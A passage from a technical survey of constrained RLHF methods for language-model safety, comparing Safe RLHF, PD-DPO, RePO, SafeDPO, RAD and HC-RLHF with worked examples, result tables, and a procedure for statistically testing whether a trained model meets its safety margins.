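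The table also shows why the loop settled. The average cost fell by 13 points between multipliers of 0 and 0.4, a slope of about 33 points per unit of λ. With that slope, gradient descent is stable for steps below 0.06, and the experiment used 0.04. A step of 0.1 would probably have made the multiplier swing from round to round, even if the model had been fully trained in each round.

Liu and colleagues prove that DPO returns π_λ when the dataset is very large and its labels are drawn at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities. Their implementation instead always labels the higher-scoring response as preferred, which weakens the KL penalty for the reason given in the discussion of MoCAN. The loop can still find a multiplier whose model meets the cost ceiling, because it measures the cost of each model it trains. But that model may not have the highest reward among those that meet the ceiling.

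### Primal–dual DPO

Constrained DPO trains on labels from score models. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* trains on the human comparisons themselves, in a method called PD-DPO. It first trains a model π_r with ordinary DPO on the helpfulness comparisons. It then trains a second model on the harmlessness comparisons with the same loss as SACPO's safety run,

−ln σ( (β/λ) [ ln(π_r(y_w|x)/π(y_w|x)) − ln(π_r(y_l|x)/π(y_l|x)) ] ),

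where y_w is the more harmful response. Training needs π_r and the new model but no reward or cost model. The first of these never changes, so an engineer can even compute its log-probabilities for the dataset in advance and unload it.

The multiplier update needs a measure of cost. In the theoretical version, several people judge whether each sampled response is safe. If 70% call a response unsafe, its estimated cost is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. If the judges all agree, the estimate is infinite, so the method needs many judges per response or a limit on the estimate. The algorithm trains K models in this way and returns one of them at random.

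For that random choice, the paper proves that the expected shortfall in the objective and the expected violation are each bounded by a term that shrinks as 1/√K, plus terms for errors in the cost estimates and gaps in the preference data. Like other guarantees for averages, this one does not cover the last model. The analysis also treats every prompt–response pair as a separate unknown, and the term for gaps in the data grows with the square root of the number of possible pairs and exponentially with the largest cost. With costs up to 20, the exponential factor alone is about 500 million. The theorem shows that the method converges with enough data, but no realistic language model has that much. The proof also works with the set of all policies, and the paper leaves the extension to networks for future work.

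A second version collects new comparisons during training and adds a bonus for responses that the data cover poorly. In theory, this removes the dependence on the original dataset's coverage, but it requires more human labelling.

The main experiments fix the multiplier λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4 rather than updating it, and train the Alpaca-7B reproduction on a single 96-gigabyte GPU. By the first-round Safe RLHF scores, models with λ from 2 to 4 did better on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts than most alternatives but worse than the final Safe RLHF model. With λ at 3, harmlessness (the negative of cost) averaged 10.60 and helpfulness averaged 0.14.

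That result needed surprisingly few helpfulness comparisons. Training π_r on 1% of the roughly 27,000 pairs lowered helpfulness to −0.69 and raised harmlessness to 12.12, probably because a π_r trained on little data stays close to the reference policy, so its reward signal is weak and safety has more influence on the final model.

An adaptive version starts from the model with λ = 2 and updates the multiplier with a public cost model. Its 20 training steps take less than an hour on four GPUs. The paper reports that this greatly improves performance, but its table of results for different ceilings is hard to reconcile with that claim.

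| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, ceiling 1.4 | 2.47 | −12.34 |
| Adaptive, ceiling 1.495 | −3.05 | −9.96 |
| Adaptive, ceiling 1.5 | −4.54 | −4.26 |
| Adaptive, ceiling 1.6 | −5.63 | 1.66 |
| Fixed λ = 3 | 10.60 | 0.14 |

All five rows use the same score models and test set. The paper's chosen ceiling of 1.495 gives a model that is worse on both scores than the one with a fixed multiplier. Raising the ceiling by 0.005 changed helpfulness by 5.7 points, far more than such a small change should. Twenty steps may be too few for the multiplier to settle, or the table may contain an error. Until someone repeats the runs, the fixed-multiplier results are the better evidence for PD-DPO, but that approach requires choosing λ by trial and error.

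### Computing cost with several constraints

The table compares the three approaches for m constraints, assuming that the one-shot and multi-shot methods use DPO with separate score models and that the multi-shot method runs T rounds.

| | One-shot | Multi-shot | Joint updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | one run | T runs, or one run's epochs split into T parts | one reinforcement learning run |
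| Sampling | once | once, then after each round | at every step |
| Scores per sampled response | m + 1 | m + 1 at first, then m | m + 1 |
| Networks in use during training | 2 | 2 | m + 3 with GRPO, 2m + 4 with PPO |

The two networks in the DPO columns are the model and its reference. Score models can run one after another before training starts, so extra constraints take more time but no more memory. Joint updating needs every score at every step. With PPO, the count of 2m + 4 follows Safe RLHF, which estimates a separate advantage for each score and so needs a value network for each. Three constraints would require ten networks, although some can be small or share weights.

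Zhang and colleagues report that multi-shot training took about 6 hours, 150 minutes more than one-shot. Sampling and scoring took about 50 minutes per update, so the difference matches three extra updates. Both methods trained for the same number of epochs, so multi-shot required no extra training. Adding another utility model as large as the first would add at most 20 minutes of scoring to each update. Safe RLHF took longer, at 10 to 20 hours on eight GPUs, though on different hardware.

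More constraints can also require more rounds. Every update adjusts all the multipliers, but correlated utilities slow the descent. If two utilities have equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, the best fixed step reduces the error by only about 10% per round in the worst direction, so a tenfold reduction takes 22 rounds, which is impractical when each round takes hours. A faster update multiplies the vector of slacks by β times the inverse of the utilities' covariance matrix instead of by a single step size. This matrix can be estimated from the responses already sampled in step 3. For the ideal policy, this update is Newton's method, which usually needs only a few rounds from a good starting point.

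A team with good score models can therefore begin with one-shot training and measure the slacks on fresh prompts, which requires one round of sampling. Retraining is worthwhile only if a slack is negative by more than its sampling error, or so far above zero that the model loses useful reward.

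## Constraints stricter than an average

A policy can meet every threshold described so far and still answer some prompts harmfully, because very safe answers to other prompts can offset the harmful ones in the average. Suppose the ceiling on average cost is 0, and two policies answer four prompts with these costs.

| Prompt | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | −6 | −1 |
| Homework question | −6 | −1 |
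| Medical question | −6 | −1 |
| Request for weapon instructions | 10 | −1 |
| Average | −2 | −1 |

Policy A is 2 points below the ceiling, even though one of its four answers is harmful. Policy B gives no harmful answers, but its average makes it look less safe than Policy A.

Training with a multiplier can produce a policy like A. The combined score of a response is r − λc, so lowering the cost of a recipe from −5 to −6 raises the score by λ, as does lowering the cost of weapon instructions from 10 to 9. If extra caution about recipes loses little reward and refusing the weapon request loses a lot, training makes the recipes more cautious and leaves the weapon instructions unchanged.

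In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) reported five training runs with Safe RLHF's method in which the average cost met its limit but the number of unsafe responses increased. One model answered questions about crime fairly safely but failed to warn that posting prank police videos on YouTube could be harmful or illegal. They called this problem "safety interference", and Peng and colleagues renamed it "safety compensation" in the 2025 conference version.

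A separate ceiling on each prompt's average, E_{y∼π(·|x)}[c(x,y)] ≤ 0 for every x, would stop prompts from offsetting one another. In the ideal problem, each prompt then has its own multiplier λ(x). But a prompt whose responses cost −10 half the time and 5 the other half would still pass, with an average of −2.5. Peng and colleagues describe their constraint as one on every prompt, but their formula is stricter than that and covers every response:

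c(x,y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y that the policy can give.

### Penalising only the violations

Their method, RePO, replaces the cost with the rectified cost c⁺ = max(c, 0). Safe responses all have a rectified cost of 0, so there is nothing negative to offset a harmful one, and the average of c⁺ is zero only if every response is safe. It is 2.5 for policy A and 0 for policy B. Training maximises

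E_π[r] − β KL(π, π_ref) − λ E_π[c⁺],

and after each batch λ rises by a step size times the batch average of c⁺. It never falls, because that average is never negative.

Peng and colleagues point out that strict feasibility is likely to fail, so λ is not an ordinary multiplier. In the rectified form it always fails, because no policy can bring the average of c⁺ below 0. No finite λ therefore removes every harmful response. For example, a prompt might have a harmful answer with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and a safe refusal with a reward of 0. If the reference policy gives each half the time and β is 1, λ must be 5.6 to reduce the harmful answer to 1%, and must rise by another 2.3 for each further tenfold reduction.

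The practical algorithm builds on PPO and splits each batch into safe and unsafe responses. For safe responses, it uses only the reward advantage. For unsafe ones, it uses (A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ), as Safe RLHF does for all responses. The split is necessary because an advantage measures a response against the value network's estimate, so a response with a below-average cost can still be unsafe. As in Safe RLHF, dividing by 1 + λ limits how safe the penalty can make the model. The algorithm also caps λ, so some violations can remain.

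Peng and colleagues tested the method on the Alpaca-7B reproduction and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The first-round Safe RLHF models supplied the reward and cost both for training and for the first three columns of results. GPT-4 judged safety on a mostly different set of prompts.

| Model | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before training | none | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
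| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3B before training | none | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO produced the most safe responses in all four comparisons without reducing average helpfulness, but it also had the lowest average cost, which is odd for a method that gives no credit for costs below zero. A model with a lower average cost tends to have fewer violations anyway, so comparing models with equal average costs would better test whether rectification prevents safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones. The Alpaca rivals were also published models from other projects. On Llama, Peng and colleagues trained all three themselves, but the SACPO model failed to meet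 even the average limit.

A small tolerance ε makes the rectified constraint easier to handle. The requirement E_π[c⁺] ≤ ε is an ordinary average constraint on the utility −c⁺, with a margin of E_ref[c⁺] − ε. If safe responses exist, some policy satisfies this constraint with strict inequality, so the multiplier is finite and the one-shot calculation applies unchanged.

### A fixed penalty on the average

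RePO rectifies each response's cost and then averages the results. Averaging first would give policy A a penalty of max(−2, 0) = 0 despite its harmful answer. Penalizing the rectified average enforces the usual average constraints, but without a multiplier that changes during training.

Let J(π) be the average reward minus the KL penalty, and let s_j be the slack of the jth constraint. The penalised objective is

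J(π) − κ Σ_j max(0, −s_j),

where κ is a fixed weight. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves, for the similar problem solved at each PPO step, that this objective has the same solutions as the constrained problem if κ is large enough compared with the multipliers. In the ideal problem over all policies, strong duality gives a short proof. Every policy satisfies J(π) + Σ_j λ_j s_j ≤ P*, where P* is the best objective that meets the constraints. If κ is at least as large as every λ_j, then

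J(π) ≤ P* − Σ_j λ_j s_j ≤ P* + κ Σ_j max(0, −s_j).

Therefore, no policy can gain by violating a constraint. In the worked example, the multiplier is 2.10, and any κ above that gives the same best policy. The engineer therefore needs only an upper bound on the multipliers to choose κ.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language models in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. Despite the title, they penalise the average cost and state that the objective does not enforce safety on each sample. The cost is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely a response is to be unsafe, and they count a response as safe if its cost is below 0.5. With a ceiling of 0.5 on the average, half the responses could score 1 if the other half scored 0.

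Their theorem states that the best policy for the penalised objective exceeds the ceiling by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max bounds the size of the reward. The proof works for rewards that are never negative, and the same argument needs 2R_max/ε if they can be. For rewards between −10 and 10, limiting the excess to 0.01 would take a λ of 2,000, while a λ of 30 guarantees only that the excess is below 0.67 on a scale that ends at 1. The duality argument above gives a sharper result, because it rules out any excess once the penalty is larger than the multiplier. Both results describe the best policy, which PPO may not find.

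In experiments, Pandit and colleagues found that a λ between 3 and 10 left many answers unsafe on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around safety training. A fixed λ of 30 made all the answers safe according to the cost model but sharply reduced the reward of many that were already acceptable. In theory, raising a penalty that is already sufficient should change nothing. Noise in the batches explains part of the lost reward. If the true multiplier is 3 and the penalty is 30, training settles where one batch in ten exceeds the ceiling, because 0.1 × 30 = 3. The average must then be somewhat below the ceiling. The size of the penalty therefore still has to be tuned.

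Pandit and colleagues also changed the cost model. They fine-tuned the last six layers of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe. They argue that Safe RLHF's cost model can give a safe response a cost above zero, because five responses yield ten comparisons but only five labels. However, Safe RLHF's loss includes the labels of both responses in every comparison. In their example, a very safe response has a fixed cost of −0.9, and people repeatedly judge another safe response to be more harmful. With one label term per comparison, the second response's cost settles at −0.45, which is below zero and therefore safe, instead of the 0.1 they calculate.

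Their measurements are more persuasive than this argument. On 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF test data, the new cost model agreed with 444 of 466 safe labels and 526 of 534 unsafe ones. They report that the older model recognised only 44 of the safe responses. This is hard to reconcile with the 85% to 96% accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured, so the two tests may have used different versions or scales. A further experiment with human judges separates the effect of the cost model from that of the penalty.

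| Cost model | Training method | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Moving multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New classifier | Moving multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The fixed penalty added 6 percentage points of safety with the old cost model and 18 with the new one. Part of the larger gain may come from a disadvantage to the moving multiplier, since a step size suited to scores that span 40 points would be far too small for scores between 0 and 1. The prompts came from the project's own collection. In a broader human comparison on 1,172 prompts, the full method had win rates of 59% on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness against Safe RLHF, but its harmlessness win rate against SACPO was only 52%.

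Pandit and colleagues penalise individual responses when they rerank the trained model's answers. They draw 10 responses and return the one with the highest r − λ max(c − d, 0), where r is the reward, c is the cost and d is the cost ceiling. If the cost model rates at least one of the 10 as safe, a large enough λ ensures that the selected response is safe or nearly safe by that model. On 80 prompts, an expert judged 76 of the selected responses safe and 73 both safe and helpful, compared with 49 and 44 for Safe RLHF. If none of the 10 is safe, the system has to refuse.

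### Excluding every unsafe response

Training can also aim at the strict constraint directly. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, start from the formula for the best policy and give every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity. The result is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) if y is safe, and π*(y|x) = 0 otherwise.

This is the best policy for helpfulness alone, with the unsafe responses removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. It needs no multiplier, but the reference policy must give safe responses at least some minimum probability on every prompt.

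In the earlier worked example, the best objective was 1.054 with no constraint and 0.553 with an average harmlessness of 0.75. Requiring every response to be harmless lowers it to −0.259, well below the reference policy's 0.5. This leaves only the harmless and truthful response, with probability 0.881, and the harmless but untruthful one, with probability 0.119. Much of the loss comes from the KL penalty. If the reference policy is safe with probability p on a prompt, a policy that is always safe must diverge from it by at least ln(1/p) on that prompt. When p is 47%, that minimum is 0.76 nats, compared with 0.55 nats for a policy that is safe 95% of the time.

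SafeDPO trains towards this policy by editing the helpfulness comparisons.

- If the preferred response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

Ordinary DPO then runs on the edited pairs, without reward models, cost models or new samples. An optional margin Δ increases the gap the loss requires between a safe and an unsafe response. In theory Δ does not change the best policy, because the ideal gap is already infinite, but during training it pushes the policy away from unsafe responses more strongly.

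A network never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so training only approaches the ideal. The editing rule also makes hard prompts hard to learn from, because it discards pairs in which both responses are unsafe. If the reference policy is safe 10% of the time on a prompt, the rule discards 81% of the pairs drawn independently for that prompt.

Kim and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and report much better safety with competitive helpfulness. They found that deleting the preference pairs in which the preferred response was unsafe was not enough. Their tests included XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous and 200 harmful ones. They acknowledge in their conference slides that strict safety makes the model more conservative.

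SafeDPO needs only a yes-or-no safety label for each response, so the label can combine several judges' verdicts. One judge might check for private data, another for dangerous instructions and a third for false statements, with a response counting as safe only if it passes all three. This replaces m thresholds with a single rule, but one judge's mistake is enough to reject a safe response. Pandit and colleagues' classifier rejected 4.7% of safe responses. Three judges with that error rate, making independent mistakes, would reject 13.5%. Such errors affect an average constraint less, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

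An engineer can also apply the strict rule to one property and average margins to the others. The best policy is then the one for r + λ·g with the forbidden responses removed. In the one-shot calculation, these responses get a weight of zero before the other weights are rescaled. A prompt whose sampled responses are all forbidden needs more samples.

### Comparing the whole distribution of costs

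Between an average and a ban on every unsafe response lies a requirement on the distribution of costs. Chittepu and colleagues state theirs in terms of quantiles. The quantile Q(q) is the cost that a share q of responses do not exceed, so Q(0.9) separates the worst tenth from the rest. The trained policy's costs are smaller in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance if

Q_π(q) ≤ Q_ref(q) for every q between 0 and 1.

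Equivalently, for every cost level, the trained policy exceeds that level no more often than the reference policy does. Such a policy cannot offset a few terrible responses with many excellent ones. However, the comparison pools all the prompts. If policy A became safe on the weapon request but gave a harmful medical answer with a cost of 10, its distribution of costs would be unchanged, so the dominance comparison would give the same result.

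Their method, RAD, does not impose dominance itself. It requires

G = ∫₀¹ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) dq ≥ κ,

where κ is now the required improvement. This puts a floor on the sum of the favourable gaps and ignores the unfavourable ones. Suppose the reference policy has two equally likely responses that both cost 1, while the trained policy's responses cost 0 and 5. The lower half of the distribution improves by 1, so G is 0.5. The upper half gets worse by 4, which adds nothing to G. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore met although the average cost has risen from 1 to 2.5.

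Lowering the bad response's cost from 5 to 4 would not change G, but lowering the good response's cost from 0 to −1 would double it. So the constraint as written rewards improvement where the trained policy is already better than the reference.

Chittepu and colleagues let R be the sum of the unfavourable gaps and prove that the average cost falls by exactly G − R, which in the example is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. They guarantee an improvement of κ only if R is zero, and they say that R typically approaches zero as training converges. Their results give G − R but not R, so a model with a large positive difference could still be worse than the reference in part of the distribution. An upper limit on R would enforce dominance directly.

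RAD can also weight the quantiles by a function w(q). Equal weights correspond to the average cost. Weights of 10 on the worst tenth and 0 elsewhere correspond to the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here is the average cost of the worst 10% of responses. Weights can also rise gradually, as in w(q) = 2q or w(q) = 3q². Weighting only the upper half removes the fault in the two-response example because it makes the favourable sum zero, but the same kind of trade remains possible within the weighted tail.

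To train the model, RAD samples responses, estimates the quantiles and gives each response credit for the quantiles that its cost does not exceed. Making low-cost responses more likely also makes high-cost ones less likely, which may be why the loophole did less damage in practice. The gradient formula leaves out the density of costs around each quantile, which is hard to estimate. Costs are usually sparse in the tail, so omitting the density understates the effect of training there.

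Chittepu and colleagues started from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and trained reward and cost models on BeaverTails. They set κ to 10 and gave Safe RLHF a cost ceiling of −10, which is the same margin because the reference policy's average cost was about 0. They used their cost model to measure safety on the BeaverTails test prompts, and GPT-4o mini to compare responses to HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. The figures are averages over three training runs, and the remaining HarmBench results are ties.

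| Quantile weights | Safe on BeaverTails | HarmBench wins against Safe RLHF | HarmBench losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Around the 90th percentile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Linear, 2q | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Power, 3q² | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |

Safe RLHF gave safe responses to 93% of the BeaverTails prompts, and the untrained reference to 55%. Only five of the seven versions beat Safe RLHF, although the paper describes the gain as consistent. On HarmBench, the versions with power and exponential weights have the clearest lead. The CVaR version's lead is smaller than the variation between runs.

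The best evidence for tail weights is that the CVaR model had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost among its worst responses. Under an average constraint, this would be a worse result. However, the CVaR, linear and 90th-percentile versions were less helpful, winning fewer reward comparisons against Safe RLHF. The other versions roughly matched it.

An engineer who wants a ceiling τ on CVaR can get one from an ordinary average constraint. Choose any level t below τ and require

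E_π[max(c − t, 0)] ≤ (1 − α)(τ − t),

where 1 − α is the share of worst responses. To keep the worst tenth at an average cost of 5 or less, with t = 2, the average excess over 2 must be at most 0.3. This is again a rectified cost with a tolerance, so the usual multipliers apply. A poor choice of t makes the constraint stricter than necessary, and trying several values on scored samples shows which one leaves the most reward.

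### Staying within the limits during training

All these requirements apply to the finished model. A primal–dual run may violate them many times before it ends, which matters if people have to read the model's responses during training or if users already talk to it. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) require every policy that generates responses during training to meet all the average thresholds.

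They use a logarithmic barrier, which adds η Σ_j ln s_j to the objective, where s_j is the slack of constraint j and η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls to minus infinity as a slack approaches zero, so the objective pushes the policy away from the boundary. Its gradient is

∇J + Σ_j (η/s_j) ∇s_j.

The barrier acts like a multiplier of η/s_j, where s_j is the slack in constraint j, so it grows as the policy approaches the threshold. At the best policy, the product of multiplier and slack is η instead of zero, so every constraint keeps some slack. In the ideal problem, this lowers the objective by at most mη for m constraints. In the worked example with two margins, setting η to 0.1 raises harmlessness from 0.75 to 0.79 and truthfulness from 0.88 to 0.93, and lowers the objective from 0.553 to 0.446.

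A barrier needs a starting policy that already exceeds every threshold. When the thresholds are set as margins b_j over a reference policy, the reference policy has a slack of −b_j, so it can be the starting point only if every margin is negative. For positive margins, the engineer first needs a model that exceeds them, perhaps from one-shot training, and can then use the barrier to improve its reward safely.

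Chen and colleagues use only human judgements. At each step, people judge whether sampled responses meet each threshold, and the algorithm estimates the slack from the share of positive answers. To find a direction for improvement, the algorithm changes the model's parameters slightly in many random directions, and people compare the responses from before and after each change. The original and changed models use the same random seed, so their responses are identical until they first sample different tokens. This greatly reduces the noise in the comparison.

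Errors in the estimated slack are dangerous near the boundary, because the algorithm divides by the slack, which is small there. The algorithm therefore uses a cautious lower estimate and limits each step so that the policy cannot cross a threshold. With high probability, every policy, including the slightly altered ones, satisfies all the thresholds. In a simulated problem and a language-model task, the slack stayed positive throughout. A primal–dual method came closer to the best reward in these experiments but repeatedly crossed the boundary.

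The main obstacle is the number of judgements required. For a model with d adjustable parameters and an allowed error of ε, the bound on this number grows as ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷, apart from logarithmic factors. With only 10 parameters and an error of 0.1, the second term is a trillion. A laboratory that trains offline with learned scores, and shows nobody the intermediate responses, has little reason to collect that many judgements. One that updates a model while people are using it has a stronger reason, but the guarantee covers only averages, so a policy like A could satisfy it at every step.

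## Checking whether the trained model meets its thresholds

A measured average can mislead because the test prompts are only a sample and the learned scores only approximate people's judgements. Adding test prompts reduces the sampling error but not the error in the learned scores.

Zhang and colleagues count a model as meeting a margin when its average score on a test set exceeds the reference policy's average on the same prompts by at least that margin. This rule works for comparing methods, but it ignores sampling error. A model whose true gain is just below the margin would pass nearly half the time, so someone deciding whether to approve a model needs a stricter rule.

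### A test for several margins

1. Set aside prompts that played no part in training the model, computing the multipliers, or choosing β, the margins or the checkpoint. Their mix of topics should match what users will ask.
2. Sample one response to each prompt from the trained model and one from the reference policy.
3. Score both responses with every utility model, and subtract the reference policy's score from the trained model's.
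4. For each constraint, compute the average d and the standard deviation s of the n differences. The lower confidence bound on the gain is d − z·s/√n.
5. Conclude that the model meets margin b_j only if this bound is at least b_j.

For one constraint and 95% confidence, z is 1.65. With three constraints, each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 15%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% by the number of constraints, which raises z to 2.13 for three constraints. The table applies this correction to 500 prompts with invented scores.

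| Utility | Margin | Measured gain | Standard deviation of differences | Lower bound | Margin met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 2.0 | 2.8 | 7.16 | 2.12 | yes |
| Truthfulness | 0.5 | 0.9 | 5.00 | 0.42 | not shown |
| Privacy | 0 | 0.6 | 3.00 | 0.31 | yes |

The truthfulness result is inconclusive. If the measured gain stayed at 0.9, about 710 prompts would be enough for a conclusive result. The engineer should draw a new, larger test set rather than add prompts to the current one until the bound clears the margin, because each recheck gives the model another chance to pass by luck.

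Without the correction, the bound for truthfulness would be 0.53 and the model would pass. The correction is necessary if people will rely on each bound separately, but not if the only decision is whether to release the model and release requires passing all three tests. A model that misses the truthfulness margin has at most a 5% chance of passing the truthfulness test, so its chance of passing all three is also at most 5%. Testing many models increases the risk of releasing one that misses a margin. If ten candidates all narrowly miss a margin and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

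Step 3 subtracts scores prompt by prompt because some prompts are harder than others for both models. Suppose harmlessness scores have a standard deviation of 8 under each model, and the two models' scores on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.6. The variance of the differences is then 64 + 64 − 2 × 0.6 × 64 = 51.2, which gives the standard deviation of 7.16 in the table and a standard error of 0.32. If each model answered its own 500 prompts, the standard error would be 0.51 and the lower bound would be 1.72, too low to pass. Each model would need 1,250 prompts to match the precision of the paired comparison.

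Huang et al. and Zhang et al. both scored two responses per prompt. Responses to the same prompt are not independent, so the engineer should average their scores and count each prompt as one observation.

Checking a limit on a rare event requires an exact binomial calculation. If none of 500 responses reveals private data, the true rate could still be 0.6%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3%, at most 8 of the 500 responses can reveal private data.

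Even a perfect solution to the constrained problem usually fails this kind of test. When a constraint's multiplier is positive, the best policy meets that constraint's threshold exactly, so the lower bound exceeds the margin at most 5% of the time. The engineer should therefore train for a larger margin than the test requires. In the harmlessness example, the model needs a true gain of about 3.1, rather than 2, to have a 90% chance of passing.

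### High-confidence Safe RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) builds this allowance into training. Its method, HC-RLHF, follows the Seldonian framework of *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), in which an algorithm must satisfy a stated requirement with probability at least 1 − δ and may otherwise return no solution. Earlier algorithms by the same researchers, including some for digital marketing, required only that performance improve with high probability. In constrained RLHF, this requirement would correspond to a margin of zero on the reward.

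HC-RLHF first divides the prompts into a training set and a safety set. During training, it replaces the usual ceiling on average cost with

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ.

K has two parts, one that shrinks as the batch grows and one that shrinks as the safety set grows. Chittepu and colleagues multiply the first by 4 and the second by 2, because a model can look safer on prompts it has trained on repeatedly than on new ones. With 128 responses per batch, 4,000 safety prompts and a δ of 0.1, K is about 0.5, most of it from the batch part. The average cost must therefore be about half a standard deviation below the ceiling, although the final test requires a margin of only about 0.02 standard deviations.

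The constraint also discourages costs from varying, whether above or below the average. Apart from constants, the penalty on a response with cost C is proportional to C + K(C − μ)²/(2s), where μ and s are the average and standard deviation of the costs. With K at 0.5, lowering a response's cost stops reducing the penalty once the cost is two standard deviations below the average.

After training, the model answers the safety prompts. HC-RLHF returns it only if

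average cost + t·s/√n ≤ τ,

where t comes from Student's t distribution and is about 1.28 for a δ of 0.1 and a large sample. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the engineer can keep the earlier model. The published pseudocode compares the bound with 0, so anyone who sets a different ceiling must subtract τ from the costs first.

The guarantee holds because the procedure can return an unsafe model only if the upper bound it computes is below the model's true average cost, which happens with probability at most δ. This limits how often the procedure returns an unsafe model, but not what fraction of the returned models are unsafe. With δ = 0.1, if training always produced models with an average cost slightly above the ceiling, the test would reject at least 90% of them, but every model it accepted would be unsafe.

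The t-test assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed. A test based on Hoeffding's inequality needs only a known range of costs, but it requires the average to be further below the ceiling. For 500 prompts, with costs between −20 and 20 and a standard deviation of 8, the average would need to be 1.92 below the ceiling to pass the Hoeffding test, compared with 0.46 for the t-test.

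Chittepu and colleagues measured the failure rate in 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, resampling 1,000 training examples for each trial. The ceiling was 0 and δ was 0.1. None of the models exceeded the ceiling on a large separate dataset. If the trials were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be just under 10%. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show that the test can reject a bad model.

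In a second experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model once for each of five ceilings, from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF's stricter training constraint alone may explain the difference. Safe RLHF might also have met a ceiling of −9 if its target had been −11.

A more serious weakness is that the cost scale has no fixed zero. HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons alone, without the safe/unsafe labels that set the zero in Safe RLHF. A ceiling of 0 therefore has no clear meaning, even if the test shows with high confidence that the average cost is below it. Testing for a margin relative to the reference policy instead, using paired cost differences, would remove the unknown offset.

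### How score errors affect the margins

Huang and colleagues prove a robustness theorem about errors in the scores. Let g_j be the true utility and ĝ_j the learned one, and draw two responses y₁ and y₀ to each prompt from the reference policy. The theorem assumes that the error in the score difference satisfies

E[(g_j(x,y₁) − g_j(x,y₀) − ĝ_j(x,y₁) + ĝ_j(x,y₀))²] ≤ ε_j²,

and makes the same assumption about the reward with an error of ε_r. If the constrained problem is strictly feasible under the learned scores, and the true best policy also meets the learned constraints, the resulting policy π̂ misses the best objective by at most O(ε_r) and margin j by at most O(ε_j). Errors that depend only on the prompt cancel.

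The constants hidden in this notation matter a great deal. In the full version of the theorem, the shortfall from margin j is at most

(ε_j/√2)(1 + √W), where W = E_ref[(π̂/π_ref)²].

W is 1 if training leaves the policy unchanged, and is always at least exp(KL). With an ε_j of 0.5, the theorem's upper bound on the shortfall is at least 1.3 points at a KL divergence of 2 nats, and at least 4.7 points at 5 nats.

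For example, suppose the reference policy gives one kind of response once in 10,000 times, and the utility model overrates it by 10 points but scores everything else correctly. Then ε_j is only 0.14. If the trained policy gives this response half the time, its measured gain is 5 points too high. The theorem's bound on the shortfall is 5.1, which covers this error. But anyone who relied on the short statement, "proportional to ε_j", and looked only at the utility model's accuracy on reference responses would expect a negligible error.

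An engineer therefore needs human judgements of the trained model's own responses. A small sample of these can correct an estimate from a larger set labelled automatically. Suppose a classifier marks 4% of 2,000 test responses as unsafe, and people check a random 200 of them. They find 8 unsafe responses that the classifier missed and 2 safe ones that it marked as unsafe, so it undercounted by 6 responses, or 3% of the sample. The corrected rate is 7%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the true rate could be as high as 10%.

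### Guarantees from a fixed set of preferences

Latham and Moharrami study the case where several sources, such as ordinary users and a protected group, have each compared the same pairs of responses and nobody can collect more data. For each source k, they derive an error bound ε_k that, with high probability, holds for every prompt and response at once. This is stronger than a bound on the average error over reference responses, so it still applies after training moves the policy away from the reference.

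With one constraint, the policy after T steps of gradient descent on the multiplier falls short of its threshold by at most

ε₂ + LR/(T + 1),

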